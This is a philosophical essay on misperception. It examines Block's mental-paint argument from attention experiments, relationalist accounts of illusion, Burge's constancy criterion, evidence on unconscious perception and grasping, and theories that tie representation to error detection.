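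*Attentional Effects on Phenomenological Appearance* notes that the conclusion that attention alters appearance remains controversial. In *Transient Attention Does Change the Appearance*, Zhang, Cai and Zhou (2019) tried to rule out bias in another way, by telling observers only after the patches had disappeared whether to report the higher or the lower contrast. Attention made a patch of 22 per cent contrast look like one of about 27 per cent, but a patch of 60 per cent look like one of about 52 per cent. So attention doesn't always increase apparent contrast, and Carrasco and colleagues may have generalised too far when they concluded that it does so across a wide range. Block's argument requires only that attention changes how the patch looks, in either direction.

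Choices alone can't establish even that. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes an artificial neural network that compared a patch of fixed contrast, 0.1 in arbitrary units, with one whose contrast varied. With a neutral cue, the network chose the two equally often when the second patch was also at 0.10. Cueing the second patch lowered the contrast at which this happened to 0.09, and cueing the fixed patch raised it to 0.11. The network presumably has no experiences, yet its choices shift in the same direction as people's.

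Block therefore also relies on other evidence. After someone stares at a tilted grating, an upright one looks tilted the other way, and the effect is stronger if the first grating had higher contrast. Attending to a grating of 70 per cent contrast strengthened the effect as much as raising its contrast to between 81 and 84 per cent. This suggests that attention acts on perception and not just on people's reports, though Block recognises that a perceptual effect could be partly unconscious. In another experiment, people adjusted the timing of two dots until they seemed to appear together. They set the unattended dot to appear about 40 milliseconds earlier than the attended one. Because they could make as many attempts as they liked, their settings are better evidence of how things seemed to them than a hurried choice would be.

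Block accepts that attention makes a patch stand out more, but argues that this is not its only effect. He says that attended things also look larger and faster and seem to happen earlier, and that looking larger isn't the same as standing out.

### Whether either percept is wrong

Suppose a patch of 22 per cent contrast is on the left and one of 28 per cent is on the right. If the viewer attends to the middle, the left patch correctly looks lower in contrast. If she attends to the left patch, the two look equal. Block agrees that this second comparison is inaccurate, but his argument is about the left patch alone, which looks different in the two cases although the patch, the light and the direction of her gaze are the same.

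If content determines how the patch looks, the two experiences must attribute different contrasts to it. If those contrasts are exact, say 22 per cent without attention and 28 per cent with it, at least one experience is wrong. But Block sees no principled way to choose how much attention is needed to see the true contrast. If seeing it required all of someone's attention, nobody talking on the phone would ever see contrast correctly. Any smaller amount would be arbitrary, especially because attention spreads unevenly across much of the visual field and keeps changing. He concludes that neither experience need be illusory.

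The experiences might instead attribute ranges of contrast, such as 16 to 28 per cent without attention and 22 to 34 per cent with it. The true value, 22 per cent, lies in both ranges, so both experiences could be accurate. Block accepts this as an account of their content but denies that it captures how the patch looks, because if the experience's character came from a range, the patch ought to look indeterminate. He points out that attention also makes the gap in a letter C look wider, though the letter has crisp edges. Saying that the attended experience is more precise or specific doesn't help either, since the patch looks *higher* in contrast and not just more definite.

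Block therefore thinks that each experience has a phenomenal component in addition to its content, which is a range of contrasts. He compares this to loudness, which presents the intensity of a sound but also depends on its pitch and duration. Two sounds of the same intensity can differ in loudness without any auditory illusion.

Watzl reports that James Stazicker defends the range view. A distant object can look somewhere between one and two metres tall without looking fuzzy. If so, an experience can represent a range while its object looks crisp, and Block's point about the letter C is much weaker.

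Watzl replies that the ranges also have to be wide enough. If attention raises the centre of the range by 6 points, the two ranges share a value only if each extends at least 3 points either side of its centre. If the range without attention is centred on the true 22 per cent, the other has to extend at least 6 points below its centre of 28 to include that value. Block reports, at second hand, that people can notice differences of about 2 points at this level. So if we set the tolerance by the differences a viewer can notice, as seemed best for lengths, the ranges may be too narrow for both experiences to be accurate. But people may well notice only larger differences when patches flash for 40 milliseconds to one side of their gaze. Watzl thinks experiments could probably settle the matter but that nobody has yet gathered the evidence.

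Another proposal is that the two experiences attribute different properties, contrast-with-attention and contrast-without-attention, and that a patch could have both. It is then hard to explain how observers can find an attended patch and an unattended one equal in contrast, since they would have no single property to compare.

*Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* argues that Block's dilemma affects everyone who accepts that attention changes the contrast an experience attributes to a patch. If the contrasts are exact, one of the experiences is wrong, whatever explains how the patch looks. If they are ranges, Block's observation that nothing looks fuzzy should count against his own account of the content too, because it is an observation about how the patch and the letter appear. Block could reply that the crisp look belongs to the phenomenal component and is no evidence about the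 content. But he would then need another reason to think that a range can't produce a crisp look, and Stazicker's example of a distant object suggests that it can.

Watzl thinks that both experiences are inaccurate. On his view, which develops a suggestion by Carrasco and others, attention distorts perception because a useful picture of the scene matters more than a faithful one. The obvious objection is that hardly anyone would ever see contrast accurately. This is much less alarming if errors come in degrees than if every inaccuracy is a gross illusion, because an experience that is off by 3 points is nearly right.

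Block's treatment of another case also supports Watzl's view. When people look at three overlapping discs of equal brightness and attend to one without moving their eyes, that disc looks darker, as all sixteen observers in Peter Tse's experiment reported. Block calls this an illusion and says that it poses no problem for intentionalists, who can treat it as misrepresentation. But here too the disc looks different only because of attention, and nobody can say exactly how much attention would reveal its true brightness. If that doesn't prevent the darkened disc from being an illusion, it shouldn't prevent the apparent contrast of a single patch from being one.

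The attention experiments therefore don't refute intentionalism, but intentionalists must choose between saying that experience represents fairly wide ranges of contrast and accepting that small errors are widespread. Even if Block is right that there is more to how a patch looks than the content of the experience, it doesn't follow that anything in the viewer has 28 per cent contrast.

### The accounts compared

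The accounts also differ over unconscious perception. An intentionalist can say that unconsciously perceiving red differs from unconsciously perceiving green in the same way as the conscious cases, because one state represents red and the other green. So an unconscious state can be inaccurate. What makes a state conscious is a further question. On Tye's theory, for instance, it depends on whether the representation is suitably available for use by the rest of the mind. Block also accepts unconscious perception, and an unconscious state could have inaccurate content without any mental paint.

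Systems without experience are a harder case. Tye describes a police radar gun that represents a Ferrari as travelling at 90 miles an hour. If the car is travelling at 80, the reading is wrong whether or not the gun feels anything. But few people would say that the gun *misperceives* the car. The semantic account explains how a state without phenomenal character can be wrong, but the state needs something more to be perceptual.

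| | Semantic account | Sense-data | Mental paint | Phenomenal intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong in an illusion? | The state's content | What the sense-datum represents about the object, or a belief based on it. The sense-datum itself has the apparent property. | The state's content. The felt quality is neither accurate nor inaccurate. | The content that phenomenal character fixes |
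| What is it compared with? | The properties that the object really has | The ordinary object, which the perceiver sees only indirectly | The properties that the object really has | The properties that the object really has |
| Is unconscious misperception possible? | Yes | No, because a sense-datum is something of which the perceiver is aware | Yes, if an unconscious perceptual state has content | Not in the basic sense, though an unconscious state might get content from its links to conscious ones |
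| Can a system without experience misperceive? | Yes, if it has perceptual states with content | No | Nothing in the view rules it out, on the same condition | No, except perhaps in a sense borrowed from conscious beings who interpret it |

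## Whether misperception needs an inner appearance

If a radar gun's false reading is not a misperception, that might be because the gun lacks an inner appearance. The argument below is that misperception doesn't require one.

1. A system misperceives a thing when one of its perceptual states attributes to that thing a property it lacks.
2. Some nonconceptual, graded perceptual states, such as visual estimates of length, attribute properties to things, and can attribute the wrong ones.
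3. A system can be in such a state although nothing inside it has the property attributed, and although the state has no phenomenal character.
4. So a system can misperceive without an inner appearance.

Because sense-data theories face difficulties, few philosophers now dispute the third premise's claim about inner items. The claim about phenomenal character is harder to establish, and the first two premises also have serious opponents.

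### Whether perception itself can be wrong

Charles Travis and Bill Brewer reject the first premise. On their relational view, also called naïve realism, perception presents things to a person without representing them as being any particular way, so any error lies in what she makes of them.

In *Are the Senses Silent?*, Wilson (2018) sets out the kind of content that Travis denies experience has. An experience with such content would represent things as being so and have a "face value" that the person could accept or decline. The content would come from the experience, not from her own judgement, and she would be able to recognise what it was. Travis thinks the way things look doesn't single out any such content, because the same look might suit a tomato, a ball or a reddish round patch.

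As Wilson points out, none of this rules out representations in a person's visual system that she knows nothing about. If an electrode puts part of her visual cortex into a state that normally has an outside cause, Travis can agree that this state misrepresents, but he disputes the claim that her conscious experience does.

In *Perception and its objects*, Brewer (2007) argues that false content is a poor explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Brewer asks whether the experience represents one line as longer than it is, the other as shorter, or both, and by how much. Brewer also thinks that a viewer who considers the four endpoints one at a time will see each where it is. Lines with those endpoints are equal in length, so if her experience also represents them as unequal, no possible pair of lines could make it accurate.

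A reasonable answer to the question about amounts is that experience needn't represent them exactly. Ian Phillips's *Illusion and Content* (2005) describes an oak seen standing above some shrubs. The experience may represent the oak as about twice as tall as the things near it, but need not specify that the difference is exactly 6.73 metres. Brewer replies that anyone who says this gives up the idea that perception differs from thought in being maximally determinate. But defenders of tolerant contents, which allow a range of lengths, have already given up that idea.

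Tolerance also weakens the argument about endpoints. If the viewer sees each endpoint only to within 2 mm, her experience could represent one line as 4 mm longer than it is and the other as 4 mm shorter without placing any endpoint outside its range. It could then represent one line as up to 8 mm longer than the other and still represent a possible scene. A larger apparent difference would require her to see the endpoints less precisely. Even if the content were impossible, the waterfall illusion suggests that perception may sometimes have impossible content.

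Brewer also argues from the case of Elly, who watches the fins shrink until they vanish. He claims that she doesn't see the lines change in length, and only comes to realise that they were equal all along. *Illusion and Content* questions this by comparing her case with the Café Wall illusion, where rows of alternately coloured bricks seem to get taller along the wall, although the mortar lines between them are parallel. When someone slides the rows into alignment, the lines seem to straighten as one watches, and it would be odd to say that only the viewer's inclination to judge has changed.

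The persistence of illusions is the main difficulty for the view that perceptual error lies in judgement. In 2004 Brewer explained illusions in terms of the mistaken judgements that an experience makes natural. Phillips replied with the case of Fritz, a psychologist who has seen so many Müller-Lyer figures that he has no inclination to misjudge them, and who is too self-absorbed to consider how anybody else might misjudge them. The lines still look unequal to him. Phillips also objected that many natural mistakes aren't illusions. For example, manure may look smelly when it is not, and a racist may naturally make false judgements about a stranger.

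Brewer's 2007 account relies instead on what he calls visually relevant similarities. Two things are similar in this way if they share enough of the properties that matter to the physical process of seeing, such as how they reflect light to the viewer's position. The Müller-Lyer figure resembles a pair of unequal lines at different distances, and a white piece of chalk under red light resembles a red one. These similarities make it understandable that someone would take the lines to be unequal or the chalk to be red, whether or not anyone does. In an illusion, the thing a person sees is similar in this way to standard examples of a kind it doesn't belong to.

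But similarities are too common to settle how a thing looks. Anil Gupta pointed out that a red piece of chalk in ordinary light resembles a white one in red light, so it ought to look white. Brewer answers that "looks" has two senses. Something *thinly* looks white if it has the relevant similarity to white things, and it *thickly* looks white if that similarity is also salient to the viewer. The red chalk thinly looks like white chalk in red light, but it rarely thickly looks that way.

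On this answer, an illusion must involve a thick look, because if thin looks were enough, everyone who saw red chalk in daylight would be having an illusion. A thick look requires something to happen in the viewer. The lines' similarity to unequal lines is salient to Fritz, although he doesn't judge them to be unequal. It is hard to see how this differs from being in a state, short of judgement, that wrongly classes the lines as unequal. Brewer accepts that looks involve classification but holds that they result from something more basic, the presentation of the lines themselves. He may be right, but the first premise requires only that some perceptual state attributes the wrong property, whether or not that state is the most basic kind of perception.

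Animals are a harder case for Brewer. He says that lines can look unequal to a child who lacks the concept of length, but only in the sense that they resemble *our* standard examples of unequal lines. That wouldn't explain why Alex the parrot picked the wrong line. Phillips (2016), in *Naïve Realism and the Science of (Some) Illusions*, notes that Brewer later allowed that animals and people can register similarities simply by sorting things in a regular way. An animal that regularly sorts equal lines with unequal ones has made an error, even if it hasn't judged anything.

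Phillips also observes that Brewer's explanation in terms of distance is a version of a hypothesis that Richard Gregory proposed in the 1960s and that has fared badly since. In the Holding illusion, for example, fins make two lines look out of alignment on the page, an effect that misleading depth cues don't obviously explain. A relationalist could appeal to another similarity, so the objection counts against Brewer's example more than against his theory.

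M.G.F. Martin has suggested that some illusions are different in kind from accurate perception, as relationalists usually say of hallucinations. John Foster objected by imagining a circle seen through a series of lenses in turn, the first of which distorts it badly and the last not at all. The series has no sharp break, yet on Martin's suggestion only the last experience is of the same kind as accurate perception. *Illusion and Content* argues that the Müller-Lyer figure raises another problem. The lengths of two lines determine which is longer, so the viewer would have to hallucinate the length of at least one line. But then she ought to point to the wrong places when asked where that line ends.

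Leddington, in *A Nonrepresentational Approach to Perception*, denies that anyone misperceives the Müller-Lyer lines. He argues that looking unequal is a real feature of the lines, which they lose when the fins are removed. A viewer who sees this feature sees the lines as they are, and goes wrong only if she mistakes *looking* unequal for *being* unequal. However, the illusion weakens with exposure, and the parrot Alex eventually stopped reporting it. The figure stayed the same, but its look changed because Alex had changed. Leddington can say that such features vary with the occasion, but a full account of the look would still have to include what changed in Alex. The obvious candidate is a state that used to represent the lines as unequal.

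### Whose error it is

Pressure sensors in the arteries help regulate the heartbeat. If one registers a higher pressure than there is, the body may respond wrongly, but the person hasn't misperceived anything. John McDowell has a similar worry about states in the visual system. He thinks they may help a person perceive, but it is the whole person who perceives, and a false estimate in one part of her need not be about the world *for her*.

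In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge tries to distinguish perception from mere sensitivity. Adams and Maher explain in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that he thinks a sensory system represents the world if and only if it has perceptual constancies, which are capacities to respond to the same feature of a thing in the same way while the stimulation of the senses varies. For example, a square table still looks square to someone walking around it, although the shape of its image on her retina changes.

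Size constancy illustrates why this might matter for error. A 100 mm line one metre away takes up an angle of about 5.7 degrees at the eye, and so does a 200 mm line two metres away, so the angle alone doesn't determine which line is there. A visual system that also has an estimate of distance, *d*, can combine it with the angle, *a*, to estimate the length as 2*d* tan(*a*/2). If it estimates the nearer line's distance as 1.1 metres, it will overestimate the length as 110 mm. A state that responded only to the angle could not have made this mistake, because the angle really is 5.7 degrees.

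Other constancies also produce errors of this kind. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, describe a theory that the visual system treats the surface that sends the most light to the eye as white. This rule usually helps it tell dark surfaces from dimly lit ones. If the theory is right, a grey card will look white when it is the brightest thing in view.

Ganson and colleagues report two answers that Burge gives to McDowell. The first is that psychologists say their theories describe ordinary animal perception, not just the machinery behind it, and Burge thinks we should take them at their word. The second is that psychologists test these theories against what people say they see, which would make little sense if the states in question belonged only to a part of the person. The first answer is weak, since scientists may describe their subject loosely. The second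 is better, but it applies only to states that people can report.

Burge's critics doubt that constancies separate perception from mere sensory registration. People judge distance partly by comparing the images in their two eyes, and Ganson and colleagues argue that this can work without any constancy mechanism. Burge answers that people see a thing as equally far away whatever its shape or colour, and he counts this as distance constancy. His critics reply that psychologists don't call every stability a constancy. A review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the worry that his arguments centre too much on vision. For instance, he treats human smell as mere registration of chemicals. Yet Block cites evidence that blindfolded people can follow a scent across grass and do worse with one nostril blocked, which suggests that they perceive where a smell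 is.

Adams and Maher argue that constancies aren't sufficient either. They say that if a simple sensory response represents nothing, a response that stays stable in varied conditions isn't different enough to represent something. A camera with automatic white balance supports their view. It corrects for the colour of the lighting, and can do so wrongly when an orange wall fills the frame, but nobody thinks it perceives the wall. Burge could reply that his claim is only about sensory systems, but then something besides constancy makes a system sensory.

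Constancies explain how a state can be wrong about a distant thing and not just about the stimulation it causes, but to meet McDowell's worry, the state should also guide what the whole animal does. When a baby wearing a prism reaches too far to the right, the baby herself misses the ball.

Cermeño-Aínsa (2024), in *What Is It Like to Be in a Pure Perceptual State?*, raises another doubt about the second premise. In one experiment, people recognised pictures that appeared for only 13 milliseconds each in a rapid series, though a later study put the figure at 53. If perception ends where concepts begin, there may be hardly any of it left to study. But the second premise requires only a state that could attribute a length without concepts, not a moment at which a person uses none. Cermeño-Aínsa also describes picture-like representations as having no truth conditions, which might mean they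 can't be wrong, though a map can be wrong without containing any sentences.

### Evidence from things people report not seeing

The best evidence that a state belongs to the whole person is often that she can report it, but the states she can report are usually also conscious, so the claim about phenomenal character is hard to test. Most of the relevant experiments use stimuli that affect people who say they didn't see them.

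In 2004, Bruno Breitmeyer and colleagues briefly showed people a coloured disc, followed by a ring that fitted closely around it. With the right timing, the ring prevents people from noticing the disc, but they still identify the ring's colour faster if the disc matched it. The experimenters found that a hidden disc's effect depended on the wavelengths of its light, not on the colour it looks when people see it. By Burge's standard this is mere sensitivity, because a state that only registers wavelengths can't be wrong about the colour of a surface.

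Liam Norman, Kathleen Akins and colleagues obtained a different result in 2014. They also hid a disc with a ring, but presented the two under different illumination. The disc could therefore match the ring in surface colour but not in reflected light, or the other way round. People responded faster when the surface colours matched. Their visual systems had apparently corrected for the lighting on a disc people didn't know was there. If so, colour constancy can occur without awareness, and the state would count as perception by Burge's test.

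The two results don't strictly contradict each other. The visual system can correct for lighting only when it has some information about the lighting, and Norman and colleagues designed their displays to provide it. But neither experiment studied perceptual error. To show that unconscious *mis*perception occurs, researchers would have to mislead the visual system about the lighting on a hidden disc, and then find that the disc speeds up responses to the wrong colour.

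Studies of illusions come closer to this. In 2011 Justin Harris and colleagues used a grey circle that looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. They hid only the background by showing a distracting pattern to one eye, and the circle's apparent brightness still shifted. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs make people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. When the researchers hid the discs in the same way, the edges disappeared. Jason Mattingley and colleagues had reported in 1995 that some patients with neglect, who after brain damage fail to notice things on their left, still experience a version of the Müller-Lyer illusion when the fins are on that side.

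In these cases people were unaware of what caused the error, but they consciously saw the circle or line they misperceived. The studies are good evidence that the brain can compute an illusion from information that never reaches awareness, but they don't show that the resulting error can itself be unconscious.

Ian Phillips doubts that there is any good evidence of unconscious perception. He argues that people who deny seeing something may have seen it weakly and be cautious about saying so. Suppose a faint disc raises a signal in a viewer's brain by one standard deviation on average, and she says "I saw it" only when the signal is at least two standard deviations above its average level without the disc. If the signal is normally distributed, she will deny seeing the disc on 84 per cent of the trials in which it appears. But if she has to choose which of two displays contained it, she can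 be right 76 per cent of the time. Her caution explains both results, so they don't show that she perceives the disc unconsciously.

An experimenter can avoid this objection by showing that people do no better than chance even when forced to choose. Phillips then raises a doubt like McDowell's. If the hidden disc merely speeds up a keypress, perhaps it affects some process in the person without her perceiving it. A convincing case would have to avoid both objections, and it isn't clear that any existing experiment does. Phillips applies the same reasoning to blindsight patients, who he thinks have severely degraded conscious vision.

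This is a powerful criticism of the experiments, but it leaves the third premise unproven rather than refuted. Even if every human perceptual state were conscious, it wouldn't follow that consciousness is what makes some of them wrong. An estimate of 108 mm for a 100 mm line is wrong because of what it represents and how long the line is. Someone who thinks phenomenal character is also necessary has to say what it contributes. They could appeal to phenomenal intentionality, on which phenomenal character supplies the content, but that returns us to the dispute between the semantic and phenomenal accounts.

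### Grasping under an illusion

People open their hands wider for larger things before they touch them. In 1995, Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Melvyn Goodale used this to compare how big a disc looks with how wide people open their hands to pick it up. They placed thin solid discs in the middle of the Ebbinghaus figure, surrounded by either large or small circles. In some trials the discs were the same size but looked different, and in others they were different sizes but looked the same. People opened their hands to a width that followed the real size of the disc much more closely than its apparent size.

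Goodale and David Milner had proposed that the brain has one visual pathway for conscious perception and another for controlling action, and the result seemed to confirm this. A person looking at the figure would then have two estimates of the same disc, a wrong one that determined how it looked and a nearly right one that controlled her hand. This would separate some visual estimates from phenomenal character, but it would not clearly help the third premise, because the unconscious estimate would be the accurate one.

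Volker Franz and others later objected that the two tasks weren't comparable. People had compared two discs with different surroundings, which makes the illusion stronger, but they had grasped only one disc at a time. When the experimenters matched the tasks, the illusion affected grasping and perception about equally. Defenders of separate pathways answered that the hand might be avoiding the surrounding circles as if they were obstacles.

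In 2016, Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested that answer with 144 participants in four laboratories. They repeated the earlier obstacle-avoidance experiments and added further conditions. The Ebbinghaus illusion did affect grasping, and obstacle avoidance couldn't explain the effect. This study should carry more weight than the original result because it was much larger and its design directly addressed the rival explanation.

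The newer evidence removes one argument for unconscious vision, but it supports the first premise. If the same error affects both the report and the grasp, it is unlikely to lie only in the person's judgement about how things look. The evidence also counts somewhat against a suggestion that *Illusion and Content* finds in Brewer's early work, that the real equality of the Müller-Lyer lines may be available to the system that guides action. Neither point is conclusive, because a disposition to act might have the wrong effects without representing anything, and the Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions may work differently.

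### Seeming without judging

Daniel Dennett agrees that there are no inner appearances, but he draws a more radical conclusion in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). One of his examples is neon colour spreading. In a typical figure, a grid of black lines on white paper has short red segments in the middle, and the white paper between these segments seems to have a pinkish glow. There is no pink ink on the page and no pink patch in the brain, and Dennett sees no reason to believe in a pink patch in the mind. He concludes that nothing is pink. It only seems to the viewer that something is pink, and this seeming consists in her judging, in some way, that it is.

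Dennett is right that the brain can represent a region as pink without making anything pink, just as a painting-by-numbers kit marks a region as pink with a numeral. But someone who knows how the illusion works judges that the paper is white, even though it still looks pink to her. She isn't contradicting herself, as she would be if seeming were judging in the ordinary sense.

Dennett could say that a part of the perceiver's brain makes the relevant judgement without her agreement. He does use "judgement" for any process that settles on a content. But a judgement of this kind need not respond to her evidence or use her concepts, and she may be unable to withdraw it. The word then covers what nonconceptualists call a perceptual state, and much of the disagreement is about terminology.

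Nonconceptual content can therefore explain the error without appealing to a judgement or an inner patch of colour. The viewer's visual state represents a region of the white paper as a particular pale pink, so the state is inaccurate. Nothing has to be pink for the viewer to be in this state, and an infant could be in it without having the concept *pink*. The state can also represent the tint as stronger near the red segments than farther away, a detail that the judgement "that's pinkish" leaves out.

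There is some evidence for a state of this sort. Yuka Sasaki and Takeo Watanabe reported in 2004 that neon colour spreading produces activity in the part of the primary visual cortex that corresponds to the region that looks tinted. This suggests that the brain does more than attach a single label to the whole figure. The finding doesn't establish that the activity represents pink, because that depends on what such activity normally responds to and how the rest of the visual system uses it.

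The proposal explains what is wrong in the illusion, but it doesn't explain why there is something it is like to see the glow. If an unconscious state could attribute the same pink to the same region, this content couldn't be what distinguishes the conscious state from the unconscious one. This is easy to miss because "the paper looks pink to her" can mean either that her visual state represents it as pink or that she has an experience with a certain character. The argument about misperception is compatible with both Block's mental paint and Tye's account of what makes a state conscious, and it gives no reason to prefer either.

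Keith Frankish goes further and treats phenomenal character itself as a kind of illusion. His "illusionism", which he defended in 2016, holds that experiences have no felt qualities, but introspection misrepresents them as having some. Galen Strawson and other critics reply that appearance and reality can't differ here, since if someone seems to be in pain, she already feels something. Frankish answers that "seems" need only mean that she represents herself as feeling something. His answer depends on a claim about introspection that resembles the third premise, that a state can misrepresent without having a felt quality of its own. The third premise doesn't depend on illusionism, because a false estimate of length could lack felt qualities even if human experiences have them. François Kammerer, who is sympathetic to illusionism, has pointed out how peculiar this illusion would be. Hardly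 anyone can make sense of a pain that only seems to hurt, whereas people who see the Müller-Lyer figure easily understand that the lines might look unequal and be equal.

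## Being wrong, detecting an error and representing it as an error

Someone who looks at the Müller-Lyer figure and thinks "it only looks longer" misperceives the line and knows that she does. Many animals presumably misperceive it without knowing it, so being wrong, detecting an error and representing it as an error each need an exact definition.

A system *is wrong* when it is in a state whose content is inaccurate. It *detects* an error when it has a signal that varies with its own inaccuracy and affects what it does next. It *represents an error as an error* when it has a further state whose content is that one of its states is inaccurate. This requires a way to represent its own states and some grasp of the difference between how those states present the world and how the world is.

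A thermometer hanging in the sun may read 31 degrees when the air is at 24. Nothing in it responds to the seven-degree difference, so it is wrong without detecting the error. A frog can also be wrong in this way. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. The frogs then struck downwards at flies above them and never learned to correct their aim. They misperceived where the flies were, as a frog looking through a prism would.

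People who put on prism glasses also miss what they reach for at first, but hit it after a few dozen attempts. When they take the glasses off, they miss in the opposite direction. The size of each miss has evidently corrected their aim, and this doesn't require them to think about their eyesight.

Experiments on mistaken responses separate detection from awareness more sharply. In 2001 Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues asked people to look away from a flash. People sometimes glanced towards it first without noticing that they had, but their brains still produced an early electrical signal that typically follows errors, about as large as after the errors they noticed. Dumsky (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, reports that when the experimenters made the target invisible, most participants could still report their detectable errors, although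 the early signal was missing. These were errors in responding rather than perceiving, but the results suggest that a brain can detect an error that the person doesn't represent.

A person can also represent an error when there is none. If a friend tells her that two unequal lines are equal, she may conclude that her eyes are misleading her, even though her vision is accurate and has detected no mistake.

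### A conflict between vision and touch

Someone looks at a small block while holding it between finger and thumb. Suppose that vision gives its width as 55 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and touch gives 50 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most precise way to combine them is to weight each by one over the square of its standard deviation:

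(55 × 1 + 50 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 54 mm.

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.9 mm, slightly lower than that of vision alone. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found in 2002 that people combine what they see and feel in roughly this way. Their participants judged the height of a ridge and relied more on touch as the experimenters added noise to what they saw.

The standard deviations also tell us how much the difference between the two estimates should vary. Its standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24 mm, so the actual gap of 5 mm is about 2.2 standard deviations. Two estimates of the same width would differ by at least that much only about one time in forty, so at least one of them is probably further off than usual.

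Suppose a person's estimate of a block's width is 55 mm by vision, 50 mm by touch, and 54 mm when the two are combined. The gap between vision and touch doesn't show which one is wrong. If the block is 55 mm wide, touch is 5 mm too low and the combined estimate is 1 mm too low. If it is 50 mm wide, vision is 5 mm too high and the combined estimate is 4 mm too high. If it is 60 mm wide, all three are too low. Vision is more likely to be right because it is usually more reliable, but a lens in front of the block could make it wrong this time. Neither sense need be wrong if the person is holding a different block from the one she sees.

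The tolerance of the contents also affects how strongly the gap implies an error. With a tolerance of two standard deviations, vision represents the width as between 53 and 57 mm, and touch as between 46 and 54 mm. A block 53.5 mm wide would make both accurate. With a tolerance of one standard deviation, the ranges are 54 to 56 mm and 48 to 52 mm, so no block could make both accurate.

A system that calculated 54 mm and then discarded the discrepancy between its estimates would not have detected an error. In 2002, James Hillis and colleagues found evidence that human perception sometimes discards such discrepancies. When two visual cues to a surface's slant conflicted, people sometimes could not distinguish that surface from one whose cues agreed. They did better when the conflict was between vision and touch, so the brain seems to keep the two senses' estimates separate even though it can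 combine them.

If the brain does keep the gap, a large one could trigger a second look or a firmer grip. That would be a fallible kind of error detection. We need arithmetic to describe the comparison, but a network of neurons could carry it out without any concept of width or error. Nothing in the calculation refers to an inner appearance that is 55 mm wide.

### Whether a system must be able to detect its errors

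Most theories of content require that a representation can be wrong. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard adds that to represent anything at all, a system must itself be able to detect errors in its representations, because otherwise they are right or wrong only for somebody else.

He objects that rival theories define error by facts that only an observer could check. On a theory like Millikan's, a frog that snaps at a pebble is wrong because of the evolutionary history of its visual state, but the frog can't compare that history with what is in front of it. It also can't check the one-way dependence between causes that Fodor's theory requires.

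Bickhard also gives a counterexample to Fodor. A transmitter molecule docks on the surface of a cell and triggers useful activity inside. A poison that mimics the transmitter can trigger the same activity only because the transmitter can, which is the kind of dependence Fodor requires. The poison makes the cell malfunction, but the cell has hardly mistaken one molecule for the other, since it doesn't represent anything.

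Bickhard's own theory starts from action. A frog that sees a fly can flick out its tongue, and if it also sees the shadow of a hawk it can jump into the water instead. To choose between these actions, it needs some internal indication of which are available and what each would lead to. Bickhard avoids circularity by making the expected outcomes internal states of the frog, because one part of a system can point to another without representing it, as a program points to a subroutine. If the frog flicks out its tongue but doesn't enter the state that normally follows swallowing food, the indication was false, and that failure can affect what the frog does next.

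The frog's readiness to act presupposes the conditions that would make the action succeed, but the frog never represents them. If the action fails, at least one of those conditions didn't hold. As with the block, the failure doesn't indicate which one.

The obvious objection is that this confuses being wrong with finding out that one is wrong. Bickhard can partly answer it, since he requires only that error be *potentially* detectable, so he can accept that the frog was wrong before its tongue reached the pebble. But even this weaker requirement is hard to defend. *Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that it is unmotivated and too strong, because theories that include it can't account for the representations that researchers posit to explain visual illusions.

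The Müller-Lyer illusion is a good test of Bickhard's view. The lines still look unequal after a person has measured them, so her visual system seems to have no signal for this error. A defender of Bickhard could reply that the whole person can detect the error with a ruler. But other animals also appear to be subject to the illusion, and they can't measure the lines. It would be odd if the same kind of visual state represented a length in people but not in other animals.

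Bickhard's argument about the frog's history also assumes that to detect an error, a system must know what makes it an error. A smoke alarm detects fires without any information about the chemistry of burning. Similarly, a toad that has tried to eat a bumblebee and been stung will leave bumblebees alone afterwards, although it knows nothing about evolution. If a theory like Millikan's is right, the sting can signal to the toad that it was wrong to treat the bee as food, even though selection determines why it was wrong. So the theories Bickhard criticises are compatible with error detection, although they don't make it part of what error is.

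Bickhard's demand is much more plausible as a condition on learning. A system without any signal of its errors can't use them to improve, and he says that anything it seems to learn must have been built in beforehand. Sperry's frogs were wrong every time they struck but got no better. Evolution can improve later generations of frogs without any frog detecting an error, but the individual frogs haven't learned anything.

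In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski quote a more modest idea of Fodor's. Macbeth is sometimes startled by the mere appearance of a dagger, but he can recover from the mistake, whereas a frog can't tell flies from pellets. Bielecka and Miłkowski treat the ability to detect an error as evidence about what a creature represents. They also distinguish two ways of correcting an internal model. Simple negative feedback can change a model without being sensitive to its content. A more complex system can check whether the model is consistent with several sources of feedback, which makes the system sensitive to the model's accuracy.

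The chapter *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* describes error detection as coherence checking. It argues that in a system with such a mechanism, whether a representation is true or false causally affects what happens next. This is a good reason to care about error detection, but the mechanism directly compares only states of the same system, which might agree with one another and still be wrong.

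### Disagreement within a model

In 2018 Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy proposed a measure of misrepresentation that compares two parts of a perceptual system. They assume that the brain models how things in the world produce sensory signals and improves this model by reducing the difference between the signals it predicts and the ones it receives.

Suppose that someone sees an animal in a field at dusk, and her brain has two hypotheses, *dog* and *sheep*. Given the sensory evidence *e*, her model implies a probability *p*(*h*|*e*) for each hypothesis *h*. Calculating these probabilities exactly is often too difficult, so the brain settles on an approximation, *q*(*h*). The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the approximation is from what the model implies:

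KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*h*) ln [*q*(*h*) / *p*(*h*|*e*)].

For each hypothesis, we take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, multiply it by the approximate probability, and add up the results. The total is zero if the distributions are identical and positive if they differ. Kiefer and Hohwy propose that the system misrepresents the world whenever the total is above zero. They say the measure is accessible from the animal's own perspective and can guide its learning, since both distributions belong to the animal.

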